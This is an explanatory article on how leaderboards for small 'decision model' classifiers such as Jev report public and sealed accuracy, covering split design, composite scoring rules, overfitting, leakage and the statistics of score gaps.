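# Public and sealed accuracy on leaderboards for small classifier models

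## What small classifiers are and why leaderboards keep some test items secret

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as an email, and picks one answer from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Many classifiers also give a probability for each answer. A small classifier is one that can run cheaply on thousands or millions of inputs a day. Developers and buyers compare these models on leaderboards, which are tables that rank models by their scores on a common test. Some leaderboards score each model twice, once on test items that anyone can download and once on items that the evaluator (the person or organisation running the test) keeps secret. The two scores can differ by several percentage points, and the difference has more than one possible cause.

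### What a small classifier returns

*What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that tests these models, contains a real example. A customer tells a company's support desk that a third payout this week has bounced, two contractors need paying by Friday, and the status page shows no fault. Jevals sent this ticket to Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI, along with four questions and the permitted answers to each.

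| Question | Permitted answers | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | billing, technical, account, sales | billing | 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | yes, no | yes | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry | frustrated | 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | yes, no | no | 0.93 |

These answers are "typed", meaning that their form is fixed in advance, so a program can use them without interpreting prose. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question: a choice from a list, a score on a scale, and a yes/no question, which the company calls a "noul" (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution). For the frustration question, Jev also returned an average level of 2.34, on a scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry). Level 2 had a probability of 0.66, so the remaining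 0.34 must have been on level 3, angry (2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34).

Software uses such numbers by comparing them with thresholds. In the code that Jevals prints beside the example, a ticket moves ahead in the queue if the probability of "needs a reply today" exceeds 0.9, so this ticket, at 0.89, stays where it is. A rule like that makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

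A traditional classifier learns a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, and its owner has to retrain it to add a category. With Jev, the user describes the options in words and can change them on every request. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can do the same job by writing out its answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's fast LLM, gave the same four verdicts as Jev on the payout ticket, but it took 1.38 seconds compared with Jev's 0.45 and returned text that a program would still have to parse.

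The simplest use is routing. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a customer writes "I was charged twice for my subscription", and the application must choose billing, technical support or account management before anyone drafts a reply. In moderation, a classifier might judge whether an email about a parcel held at customs is a phishing attempt. For one such email with a suspicious payment link, Jev put the probability at 0.96. Developers also use these models to check the output of other models. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) describes a small model that judges whether an AI agent followed a policy or completed its task. A single agent can generate hundreds of such questions in one job, so cost matters a lot. One Jev request of 434 tokens (word fragments, the units providers bill for) cost about $0.00002.

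### The arrival of decision models

Classifiers are decades old, but the current wave began on 14 September 2026, when TypeSafe's founder, a former OpenAI researcher, released Jev in early access. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, called it the first "System One model", after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred Maggie Appleton's term "decision model", which became the usual name. A decision model is a classifier that takes a text or record together with typed questions and returns typed answers with probabilities.

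TypeSafe did not release Jev's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can use Jev only by sending requests to the company. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, sent 10,000 requests to infer roughly how the model works. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) found no model card (the usual document on a model's training and limits) and no public benchmark scores. backnotprop (2026), in *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, also complained that TypeSafe had skipped published evaluations and that people were building Jev into real decisions without testing it. Almeida's post mentions "published evals", but in a remark about speed. Either way, anyone who wanted to know how accurate Jev was on a given task had to measure it themselves.

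Imitations appeared within days. Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 new code repositories exploring Jev in five days. By 21 September, Willison had pointed to a recreation called Kev and to JevBench, an online leaderboard for "Jev-class" models. Kev comes in three sizes (0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters) and is built on Qwen 3.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download.

Larger companies took a few weeks to release comparable models. Amazon Web Services released the open-source Strands Decider 2B at the start of October (Qatar Living, *Amazon launches open-source AI model designed to make fast decisions*, 2026). OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that other programs can call, was out by 6 October. It takes the same three question types as Jev and also accepts images (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026). OpenAI announced general availability on 22 October (*Build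 more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Microsoft introduced Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October, and Google announced its entry on 11 November (Choi and Yu, *Gemini Decisions API*, 2026). Saha (*How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, 2026) also lists products from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare. Several of these models are large for "small" classifiers (the Perplexity model in Saha's comparison has 27 billion parameters), but they all cost little to run.

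The products also have nearly interchangeable interfaces, and Microsoft and TypeSafe both charge $0.042 per million input tokens. Accuracy is therefore one of the few differences a buyer can use to choose between them, which makes a leaderboard position valuable.

### Why a score on familiar items stops being an estimate

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's top answer is correct. backnotprop gave Jev 30 random poker situations and took the correct plays from a solver, a program that computes them. Jev's choice matched the solver's in 19 of them (63%). Accuracy doesn't measure how close a call was. When Jevals asked Jev what should happen to a risky command from a coding agent, Jev gave 0.50 to asking a human first and 0.49 to blocking the command outright. An accuracy score would count that answer as fully right or fully wrong.

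Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to choose between versions and settings, such as which base model to use, how to word the questions and where to put the threshold. They leave the test data untouched until those choices are final. Saha shows why even a threshold needs its own data. If a model gives every faulty conversation a score of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10, it catches no faults at the default threshold of 0.50, but at 0.30 it catches all of them with no false alarms. Saha advises choosing the threshold on some of the labelled examples and measuring the result on the others.

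This care is needed because the test score is meant to estimate accuracy on future tickets, and the estimate is fair only if the test items were not used to make or choose the model.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a classifier, each right on 85% of tickets in the long run, and tests both on the same 100 items. By luck, one scores 88 and the other 83, and the developer keeps the one that scored 88. The developer has done nothing improper, but the 88 overstates the model's accuracy. The three extra points came from a few test items that happened to suit it, so its expected score on 100 fresh items is still 85. Repeatedly choosing or tuning models by their scores on the same test items, until those scores exceed true accuracy, is called adaptive overfitting.

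Training on the test items does more damage. A program that stored the correct answers to 100 tickets would score 100% on them but be useless on any new ticket. Real models don't memorize this completely, but any test item or close copy in the training data can raise the score through memory alone. This is called leakage or contamination.

Evaluators who report two scores on a leaderboard are trying to keep one set of test items free of both problems. The public split contains the items that developers can see or get scores on during development. The sealed split, which other writers call private, hidden or held-out, contains the items that the evaluator keeps secret. A model's gap is its public accuracy minus its sealed accuracy, in percentage points. A developer who never looked at the public split would get as trustworthy a score on it as on the sealed split, but outsiders can't easily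 tell who looked.

### The two-part test in competitions

Machine-learning competitions on platforms such as Kaggle brought the two-part test into wide use. Entrants upload predictions repeatedly over weeks or months and want feedback as they go. If the platform scored every upload on the whole test, entrants could use the scores to tune their models to the test items, and the final ranking would favor those who had done this most. The platform therefore computes the public score, which it shows during the contest, on only some of the test items. After the contest closes, it ranks entrants by the private score, computed on items for which they received no feedback.

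Platforms differ in which test items the private score covers, and this affects what a gap between public and private scores means. DrivenData, which runs data-science competitions, said on its forum that it generally uses a third to a half of the test items for the public leaderboard and bases the final ranking on the entire test set. Its private score therefore includes the public items. Suppose half the items are public and an entrant gets 90% on those and 80% on the rest. The final score is 85%, so the two leaderboards differ by 5 points, although accuracy on the hidden items is 10 points lower than on the public ones. With a third of the items public, the same entrant would show a difference of 6.7 points. Comparing gaps across leaderboards therefore requires checking whether "private" refers to the hidden items alone, as "sealed" does here.

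Contests also have a closing date, after which uploads don't count. Leaderboards for models usually have no closing date, so developers can keep releasing new versions after seeing how the last one scored.

### Who runs the test

A sealed split requires the evaluator to run the models, because developers cannot test a model on items they do not have. On some leaderboards, the evaluator sends every model the same items and records the answers, as Jevals does. On others, developers run the test themselves and report the results.

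Microsoft's launch figures are self-reported. In *Microsoft-Decision-1*, Srivastava (2026) reported that the model had the highest accuracy in the company's own comparison, which covered 36 benchmarks and nearly 150,000 questions kept out of training. For version 1.1, in November, Microsoft reported an average accuracy of 78.8% on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions. The tests are large, and keeping the questions out of training guards against leakage, but it does not by itself stop a team from choosing between versions by their scores on the same questions. The team that builds the model also picks the benchmarks and the rival models. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, observed that independent validation of the launch figures was limited. The two accounts also differ on which model was the runner-up and how much faster Microsoft's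 model was. Srivastava reported that it ran 4.5 times faster than Quyet-1.0-Large, while Smith, four days later, reported that it ran 2.5 times faster than H2O-Lightning-4B.

A developer's speed figure can differ greatly from an outside evaluator's. Almeida described Jev as two orders of magnitude (about 100 times) faster than existing LLMs. Jevals measured typical response times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six LLMs, so Jev was at most about five times faster. Both figures can be correct, because TypeSafe, the developer, and the outside evaluator chose different models to compare with Jev. Almeida's comparison was with frontier models that take between 3 and 329 seconds to respond, and Jevals tested a faster set.

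### One row with two scores

Suppose that an evaluator has run every model on both splits and that the leaderboard contains this invented row.

| Model | Public accuracy | Sealed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93% | 85% | 8 points |

The gap may be due to chance. Any score on a limited number of items has some chance error, whose typical size is the standard error. If the splits are small enough, this error alone can produce an eight-point gap, even if the splits are equally difficult and there was no tuning.

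The sealed items may also be harder, for example because their tickets are longer or their categories are easier to confuse. Model A would then still be about 93% accurate on new tickets like the public ones, and models that nobody had tuned for this leaderboard would lose a similar number of points from public to sealed items.

The developer may instead have tried many versions and kept the one that did best on the public split. That would be adaptive overfitting, and 85% would be the better estimate of accuracy on new tickets.

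Leakage would also make 85% the better guide, but it would have to be extensive to explain the whole gap. If Model A classifies 85% of unleaked items and all leaked items correctly, about 53% of the public split must have leaked to raise the public score to 93%. A smaller leak could explain part of the eight-point gap, and something else the rest. A reader cannot tell from the row alone which of these happened, or how much each contributed.

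## How two leaderboards for decision models are built and scored

The invented row for Model A held two accuracies that a reader could subtract. JevBench and the Jev Decision Index, two real leaderboards that appeared within weeks of Jev's release, are harder to read because their evaluators combine several measurements into one score and rank models by it. A model's position therefore depends on which test items the evaluators included, how they ran the models and how much weight they gave each measurement.

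Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) reports the results of JevBench, a test that the site wrote and runs itself. The Jev Decision Index is an unofficial community project on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Park (2026) explains in *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리*, a Korean overview of open-source decision models, that apolinário, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, created the index to test every imitation of Jev in the same way. Each project had reported its own results on benchmarks it chose itself, so nobody could tell which came closest to the original.

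### Collecting and splitting the items

Version 1.2 of JevBench, which Benchmark Heaven scored on 20 September 2026, has 534 test items in four tiers: 72 easy, 96 standard, 146 judge and 220 hard. The site calls these items decisions. The judge tier includes yes/no items in which the model assesses an answer.

Benchmark Heaven publishes the harness (the program that sends items to a model and records its answers), the scoring rules and a set of "public tasks", all under a license that lets anyone reuse them. The term "public tasks" implies that other tasks are unpublished. But the results don't show which of the 534 decisions are public, and they include only one accuracy for each tier, so readers can't compare public and unpublished accuracy. If accuracy is lower on the unpublished items, the public ones would partly mask the difference, as in DrivenData's final scores.

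JevBench has continued to change since version 1.2. Park reported that by 5 October two newer models, Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B Q8 (73.2), had passed Jev (72.1). These are also composite scores, which don't separate public from sealed accuracy.

The Jev Decision Index separates public from private tests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an article from a machine-run audit site, describes the leaderboard as of 19 October, when it ranked Jev and 173 open reproductions of it. The main ranking uses a "Full" score, which gives 20% of the weight to public benchmarks, 50% to private tests of the same skills, and 30% to private tasks from new domains.

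The two private parts detect different faults. If the public benchmarks contained support tickets, for example, a same-skill test might use new support tickets and a new-domain test might use insurance claims. A model that had memorized the public tickets would lose points on both tests, while one that had learned only to route support tickets well would lose points just on the insurance claims. The second model's public score would still be a fair estimate for a company that wanted its tickets routed. Both faults lower the Full score, so a reader needs the separate scores to tell them apart.

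Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a third leaderboard, also called a Decision Index. In version 2, released on 8 November, it too raised the share of the score that comes from private data, from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming. A new private test of 1,500 documents, including résumés, receipts and invoices, accounts for 30 of those 45 percentage points. The company dropped a public benchmark, WildGuardTest, on which scores had bunched near the top. Another 15% of the index comes from the company's own implementation of a benchmark designed by TypeSafe, one of the competing developers.

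### A middle set for developers

Developers want to know how a new version will do on the sealed split before they release it, but the public split is a poor guide once they have tuned to it. If they ask the evaluator for a sealed score for each version, the sealed split gradually becomes another source of feedback.

Vals AI's *Methodology* describes a way round this, though for general language models and agents rather than small classifiers. Most of the company's own benchmarks come with three sets of items:

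- The public validation set is open to everyone and shows what the items look like.
- The private validation set is larger. Vals AI licenses it to companies, which use it for their own internal testing.
- The test set never leaves Vals AI, and the published results for these benchmarks come from it alone.

A developer with a license can run fifty versions of a model on the private validation set without learning anything new about the test items. If the developer tunes too closely to that set, its forecast becomes too optimistic, but the published score is unaffected. On the Jev Decision Index, by contrast, a fifth of the Full score comes from items that developers can study.

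The middle set is useful only if results on it predict results on the test set. Vals AI gives its customers statistical evidence that the two are correlated. That evidence supports using the middle set to compare ordinary models, but it is weaker for a model tuned on the middle set, because tuning can raise the score there without raising the test score. The design also requires a third batch of items, and it lets companies that pay for a license learn more about the test than those that don't.

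### Running the models

Benchmark Heaven sent each model one request at a time from a server in Germany. Jev's cost was simple to calculate because TypeSafe runs the model and publishes a price. At about 950 input tokens per decision and $0.042 per million tokens, 1,000 decisions cost $0.040. The median response took 0.65 seconds, longer than the 0.44 to 0.48 seconds that Jevals measured.

Many of the other entries were open models that had no price or commercial service. Benchmark Heaven estimated their cost by pricing them as a large hosting provider would. It also doubled the response times it measured for self-hosted models and demonstration services, to allow for the load on a busy service, and added 0.15 seconds for models on its own servers. The site labels this adjustment an assumption. Speed and cost together make up half of the JevBench Score, so these models' ranks depend in good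 part on estimates.

The set-up can also affect accuracy. Laya, an open model that finished fourth, ran through its own software package, which cuts off each question after 512 tokens, so the model never received the longer texts in the hard tier in full. Its low accuracy score (63 out of 100) reflects both the model and the package, and a buyer who ran Laya another way might get a different result.

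Three of the 21 entries did not finish every tier in time. Benchmark Heaven lists their results below the ranking, without a position.

For the Jev Decision Index, apolinário runs the models through the same tests on the same type of graphics chip. According to Park, version 0.2.1 covered 70 models and 38 benchmarks. The scoring code is public, but only the maintainers can run the private tests.

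### Entries that share a model

Many products in this field are new software around somebody else's model, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a separate entrant.

A service called classifier.dev had the highest score on JevBench 1.2, 84.8 compared with Jev's 75.4. But according to its website, its fast tier is Jev, so Benchmark Heaven listed it as an unranked "honorable mention" to avoid ranking the same model twice at two prices. Both entries scored 90 for accuracy. The service's advantage was mostly in cost, and it depends on the generous assumption that customers use their whole allowance every day. A $20 monthly subscription covers 200,000 classifications a day, which comes to $0.0033 per 1,000 at full use. A customer who used a tenth of the allowance would pay $0.033 per 1,000, not far below Jev's $0.040.

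openJev Verdict, in tenth place, posed a different problem. Its repository contained no weights. Its configuration file was identical, byte for byte, to the one for rlcd-modernbert-151m, a model from another project, so Benchmark Heaven ran that project's published weights with Verdict's software. The results that Verdict's developer advertised came from a further version that nobody could yet download. The tenth place therefore says little about the advertised model. Benchmark Heaven explains this in a note and plans to test the missing version when it becomes available, but a reader who sees only the ranking would not know.

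These two decisions are consistent if the aim is to keep one set of weights from occupying two places. Entries that start from the same model are harder to classify. SemIf, in second place, scored 86 for accuracy and open-alternative-jev, in fifth, scored 76, though both use Qwen3.5-4B. How the software presents the question to the model evidently matters, and small models can be sensitive even to the order of the options.

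Many of the projects that the Jev Decision Index tracks share models. Park counted 66 projects, 18 of which added no new weights. These 18 run the text through an existing language model once and read the probability it assigns to each permitted answer, instead of having it write a reply. One of them, Decider chat, uses Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. In version 0.2.1, Decider chat scored 57.33, just below Jev's 57.91.

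Rankings are hard to interpret when several entries are versions of the same model. If five versions score slightly above a rival, the rival drops five places, although a buyer would count them as one competitor. To know how many distinct alternatives rank above a model, a reader has to look up which underlying model each higher-ranked entry uses.

### How JevBench turns four measurements into one score

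JevBench calls its accuracy score Intelligence. The score is a weighted average of accuracy on the four tiers, and the weights differ from the tiers' shares of the items.

| Tier | Decisions | Share of decisions | Weight in Intelligence | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 13% | 14% | 100.0% |
| Standard | 96 | 18% | 28% | 99.0% |
| Judge | 146 | 27% | 28% | 94.5% |
| Hard | 220 | 41% | 30% | 74.1% |

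With these weights, Jev's Intelligence score is 90.4. Its plain accuracy was lower, at 87.6% (468 of 534 correct), because the hard tier contains 41% of the decisions but carries only 30% of the weight in the Intelligence score. The hard-tier accuracy of 74.1% is more relevant to someone whose work consists of hard cases.

Benchmark Heaven then combines Intelligence with scores for calibration, speed and cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It takes their geometric mean, which means multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root:

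JevBench Score = (Intelligence × Calibration × Speed × Cost)^(1/4)

The geometric mean of Jev's four scores is (90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4. A single weak score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

The ranking can therefore differ greatly from the order by accuracy, as four of the 17 ranked models illustrate.

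| Model | Rank | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | JevBench Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 1 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 75.4 |
| Laya | 4 | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 11 | 96.8 | 90 | 78 | 28.5 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model run at a low reasoning setting, had the highest Intelligence score but finished eleventh overall. It was more accurate and better calibrated than Jev and only a little slower, but it cost $0.242 per 1,000 decisions, six times as much as Jev. The cost score drops by about 30 points for every tenfold increase in price. Answering every question correctly would have raised Luna's overall score by only about half a point. For Luna to match Jev's overall score at the same accuracy, its price would have had to fall to about $0.05 per 1,000 decisions.

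Visitors to the site can change the weights, but Jev still ranks above Luna under the option called "Emphasis on Accuracy". This option gives Intelligence 60% of the weight, speed and cost 20% each, and calibration none. On the published scores, Jev then gets about 80 and Luna about 73. Leaving out cost and weighting the other three equally would put Luna ahead, at about 88 to Jev's 85.

Whether Jev deserves first place depends on what a mistake costs. On a workload with the same mix as the Intelligence score, Jev would make about 96 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and Luna about 32. Luna would cost 20 cents more, or about a third of a cent for each mistake avoided. That would be well worth it for a company that loses several minutes of staff time on every misrouted ticket. A company that sorts ten million low-value items a day would spend about $400 a day on Jev or $2,400 on Luna, and might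 accept the extra mistakes to save money.

Missing and zero scores need special treatment, because a single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. Qwen3.8 27B was so expensive that its cost score was 0, yet its overall score was 25.5, which matches the result of replacing the 0 with 1: (75 × 92 × 61 × 1)^(1/4) = 25.5. The same happens when a system returns answers without probabilities, because Benchmark Heaven counts its calibration as zero. Such a system scores badly however accurate it is, even though a buyer who needs only the top answer doesn't need the probabilities.

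### Two other scoring rules

Artificial Analysis reports cost and speed separately from its main score, so general language models can finish above the decision models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 and GPT-6 Luna scored 76, both at their maximum settings, while the best decision model, Drex Max v1.1 from Nace AI, scored 73. GPT-6 Luna cost 15 times as much as Drex Max and took about 11 seconds per task, compared with about a quarter of a second for Drex Max.

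The main score still mixes accuracy with something else. For each question, Artificial Analysis calculates

Decision Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A correct answer with a probability of 0.9 earns 99.5 points, and a correct answer with 0.5 earns 87.5. A wrong answer earns 37.5 points at a probability of 0.5 but only 9.5 at 0.9. The rule rewards a model that is unsure when it is wrong, which is useful to a business that sends unsure cases to a person.

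The Decision Score can also hide a large difference in accuracy. Averaged over a whole test, it equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), where the Brier score is the average of (p − c)². On the private document test, a model called Clef passed 36% of the documents with a Brier score of 0.27, and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24% with a Brier score of 0.15, so both received a Decision Score of 54.5.

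The pass rule on the same test, by contrast, turns small differences in accuracy into large ones. Each document has 15 questions, and the model passes only if it answers all of them correctly. Drex Max answered 97% of the individual questions correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 99%, but they passed 63% and 92% of the documents. If each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.97^15, or 63%, which matches Drex Max's result. The strict rule suits a task such as processing an invoice, where one wrong field may spoil the result, but it would exaggerate the difference between the models for someone who needed only one answer per document.

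Costs depend on the test in a similar way. Some services charge once for reading a document, however many questions the customer asks about it, and others charge again for every question. GLiDE v1.2 charges each time, so a document with 15 questions uses about 63,000 input tokens, compared with about 9,000 for Drex Max. GLiDE's list price was a third higher than Drex Max's, but its cost per task was nearly eight times as high. Their costs would have been much closer on a test with one question per document.

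### How the order changes on the Jev Decision Index

The maintainers of the Jev Decision Index rescale the private scores before adding the three parts together, because the private tests may be harder than the public ones. They do this with constants from 21 stock models.

Suppose stock models averaged 70 on the public benchmarks and 60 on a private test. Adding 10 points to every private score would put the two on a common scale without changing the order of the models. Multiplying every private score by 70/60 would too, but it would also widen the differences between models on that test and so give it more influence on the ranking. With either method, a rescaled score is no longer the percentage of items a model answered correctly, so subtracting it from the public score does not give the gap in accuracy.

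The Stochastic Parrot compared the order by Full score with the order that the public benchmarks alone would give:

| Comparison of the two orders | Result |
|---|---|
| First place | same model |
| Models in both top tens | 7 |
| Median move | 6 places |
| Models that moved 10 places or more | 52 of 174 |
| Largest move | 35 places |
| Rank correlation | 0.979 |

Jev 1.14 ranked 20th on the public benchmarks, with 60.70, and 13th on the Full score, with 61.53. If the Full score is a plain weighted average, Jev's rescaled private scores must average about 61.7, one point above its public score. Jev could rise seven places with such a small difference because many models have nearly the same score and some of its rivals did worse on the private tests.

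TypeSafe released Jev before the Index existed, so Jev may have risen seven places because other developers had tuned their models to the public benchmarks. Jev could equally have an advantage in the new domains, or have been lucky.

A rank correlation of 0.979 suggests that almost nothing changed, yet nearly a third of the models moved ten places or more. Both are true because of how the coefficient works. Spearman's rank correlation, the measure used here, is

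ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and a value near 0 means that they have nothing to do with each other. With 174 models, a coefficient of 0.979 means that the squared moves average about 106, which corresponds to a typical move of about 10 places. Two random orders of the same models would have a typical move of about 71 places. Ten is small by comparison, so the coefficient is close to 1. Even the largest move, 35 places, lowers it by only about 0.001.

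The calculation is also a modest check on the audit. If the moves follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a typical size of 10 places, their median should be about 7, and about a third of the models should move 10 places or more. The audit reported a median of 6 and a share of 30%, close to both values. This makes an arithmetic error by the audit site less likely, but it does not confirm the underlying scores.

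The coefficient is the least useful number in the table for a buyer. It is high mainly because strong models score far above weak ones on any test, but buyers usually choose among the leading models. Three of the top ten models by public score were not in the top ten by Full score.

The coefficient also overstates how well the public and private tests agree. The public benchmarks supply 20% of the Full score, so the public score is partly compared with itself. Correlating the public score with the private components alone would measure agreement better.

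The Index gives models with close scores a shared rank. Jev is 13th among individual models but belongs to the fifth group. Grouping discourages readers from taking tiny differences seriously, but two models in different groups may have closer scores than two in the same group. For example, garas scored 58.34 and was in the seventh group, while Wald-26B-A4B scored 58.29 and was in the eighth. The Stochastic Parrot found 29 pairs of neighboring models in different groups whose scores differed by less than 0.9 points.

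### Publishing and updating the results

Benchmark Heaven publishes the JevBench results as a data file with a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) that lets anyone check whether a copy has been altered. It also keeps the version 1.0 results online. These records matter because the tests and models change quickly.

Jev's score on JevBench fell from 75.4 on 20 September to 72.1 by 5 October. Its score on the Jev Decision Index rose from 57.91 in version 0.2.1 to 61.53 two weeks later, but in that time Jev went from having no open model above it to 13th place. These changes don't show whether Jev itself got better or worse, because TypeSafe had updated the model from version 1.13.0 to 1.14 by the time of the October audit, the Index had grown from 71 or fewer entries to 174, and evaluators can change items, prices and weights between versions. Scores can be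 compared fairly only if they come from the same version of a test.

A published score is more useful with an estimate of its chance error. Vals AI reports a standard error beside its benchmark scores. For a benchmark with several parts, it multiplies each part's standard error by that part's weight, squares the products, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the sum of the weights. The same method, applied to Jev's results on the four tiers of JevBench, gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for its Intelligence score of 90.4. Most of that error comes from the hard tier, where Jev's accuracy was furthest from 100%.

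## How large a gap chance or a harder test can produce

Chance and harder sealed items can each produce a gap between public and sealed accuracy without tuning or leakage. An evaluator can estimate how many points each is likely to account for, and only the rest of the gap needs another explanation.

### The standard error of a score and of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the typical size of this chance error is

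standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of random draws of test items, a model's score lies within 1.96 standard errors of its long-run accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

The public and sealed splits contain different items, so their chance errors are independent. To get the standard error of the gap, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root:

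standard error of gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In the invented row, Model A scored 93% on the public split and 85% on the sealed split. The significance of this 8-point gap depends on the number of items.

| Items in each split | Standard error, public | Standard error, sealed | Standard error, gap | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.6 to 16.6 |
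| 400 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 to 12.3 |
| 1,600 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 to 10.2 |

With 400 items in each split, an 8-point gap is more than three and a half standard errors. If Model A were equally accurate on both kinds of item, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than once in 3,000 tests. With 100 items in each split, it would do so about once in 15, so the gap would be weak evidence that Model A's accuracy differs between public and sealed items.

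A large public split doesn't make up for a small sealed one. With 1,000 public items and 100 sealed items, the standard error of the gap is still 3.7 points, nearly all of it from the sealed split.

Real tests are often small enough for chance to matter. Jev's accuracy of 74.1% on the 220 hard items of JevBench has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 80%. A gap of 5 points between this tier and another of the same size could easily arise by chance.

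Searching a long leaderboard for suspicious gaps requires a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors. If none of 174 models had a true gap, an average of about nine would still fall outside the 95% range by chance.

### When the formula understates the error

Jev answered all 72 easy items on JevBench correctly, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if Jev could never fail an easy item. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that ranges calculated with this formula are too narrow. At 100 items, the supposed 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%. For 72 correct answers out of 72, it runs from 94.9% to 100%.

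Related items cause a larger error. Decision models often answer several questions about one text, and a model that misreads a ticket may get all of them wrong. Four such questions then carry less information than four questions about separate tickets. The usual correction is to multiply the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions per text and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on questions about the same text. Suppose Model A's 400 items in each split were really four questions about each of 100 tickets, with ρ at 0.5. The standard error of its gap would rise from 2.2 to 3.5 points. If ρ were 1, the four questions would count as one and the error would be 4.4 points, as with 100 items.

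Evidence on how much related questions increase the error in a score comes from language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error corrected for this grouping was three times the simple one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 math problems from a larger pool and measured how much a model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, the simple 95% range contained the score on the whole pool only 51% of the time.

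The correction can also be small. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. The decision model Drex Max passed 63% of documents with 15 questions each, about as many as it would have if its errors were independent. An evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ from the answers, which readers can't do if a leaderboard publishes only total scores.

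Ignoring such complications seems common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines for language models produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of Model A's leaderboard, the standard error of the model's gap at 400 items would be 3.7 to 5.5 points, and the case against chance would be moderate to weak.

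### Comparing two models on the same items

A ranking depends on differences between models, and the formula for a gap between splits is wrong for those differences. Two models scored on the same test get the same easy and hard items, so part of the chance variation in their scores is shared. If the sample contains unusually many confusing items, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than the scores do.

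McNemar's test uses this fact by counting only the items on which the models disagree. Let b be the number of items that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second got right. The statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and values beyond about 1.96 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller's more general formula for paired differences leads to the same statistic if one assumes that the models are equally accurate.

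Suppose two models take a test of 400 items and disagree on 40 of them. The first is right on 24 of these and the second on 16, so the first leads by 8 items, or 2 points, and z = 8/√40 = 1.26. If the models were equally good, the disagreements would split like coin tosses, and 40 tosses split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time, so the lead doesn't show that the first model is better. With the same 40 disagreements, it would have needed a split of 27 to 13, a lead of 3.5 points, to pass the usual significance threshold.

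A lead of 2 points can still be convincing when the models are very similar. If two versions of one base model disagree on only eight of the 400 items and the first version is right on all eight, it also leads by 2 points, but z is 2.83. Eight fair coin tosses all land the same way less than 1% of the time. Such comparisons are common on these leaderboards because many decision models share their underlying weights.

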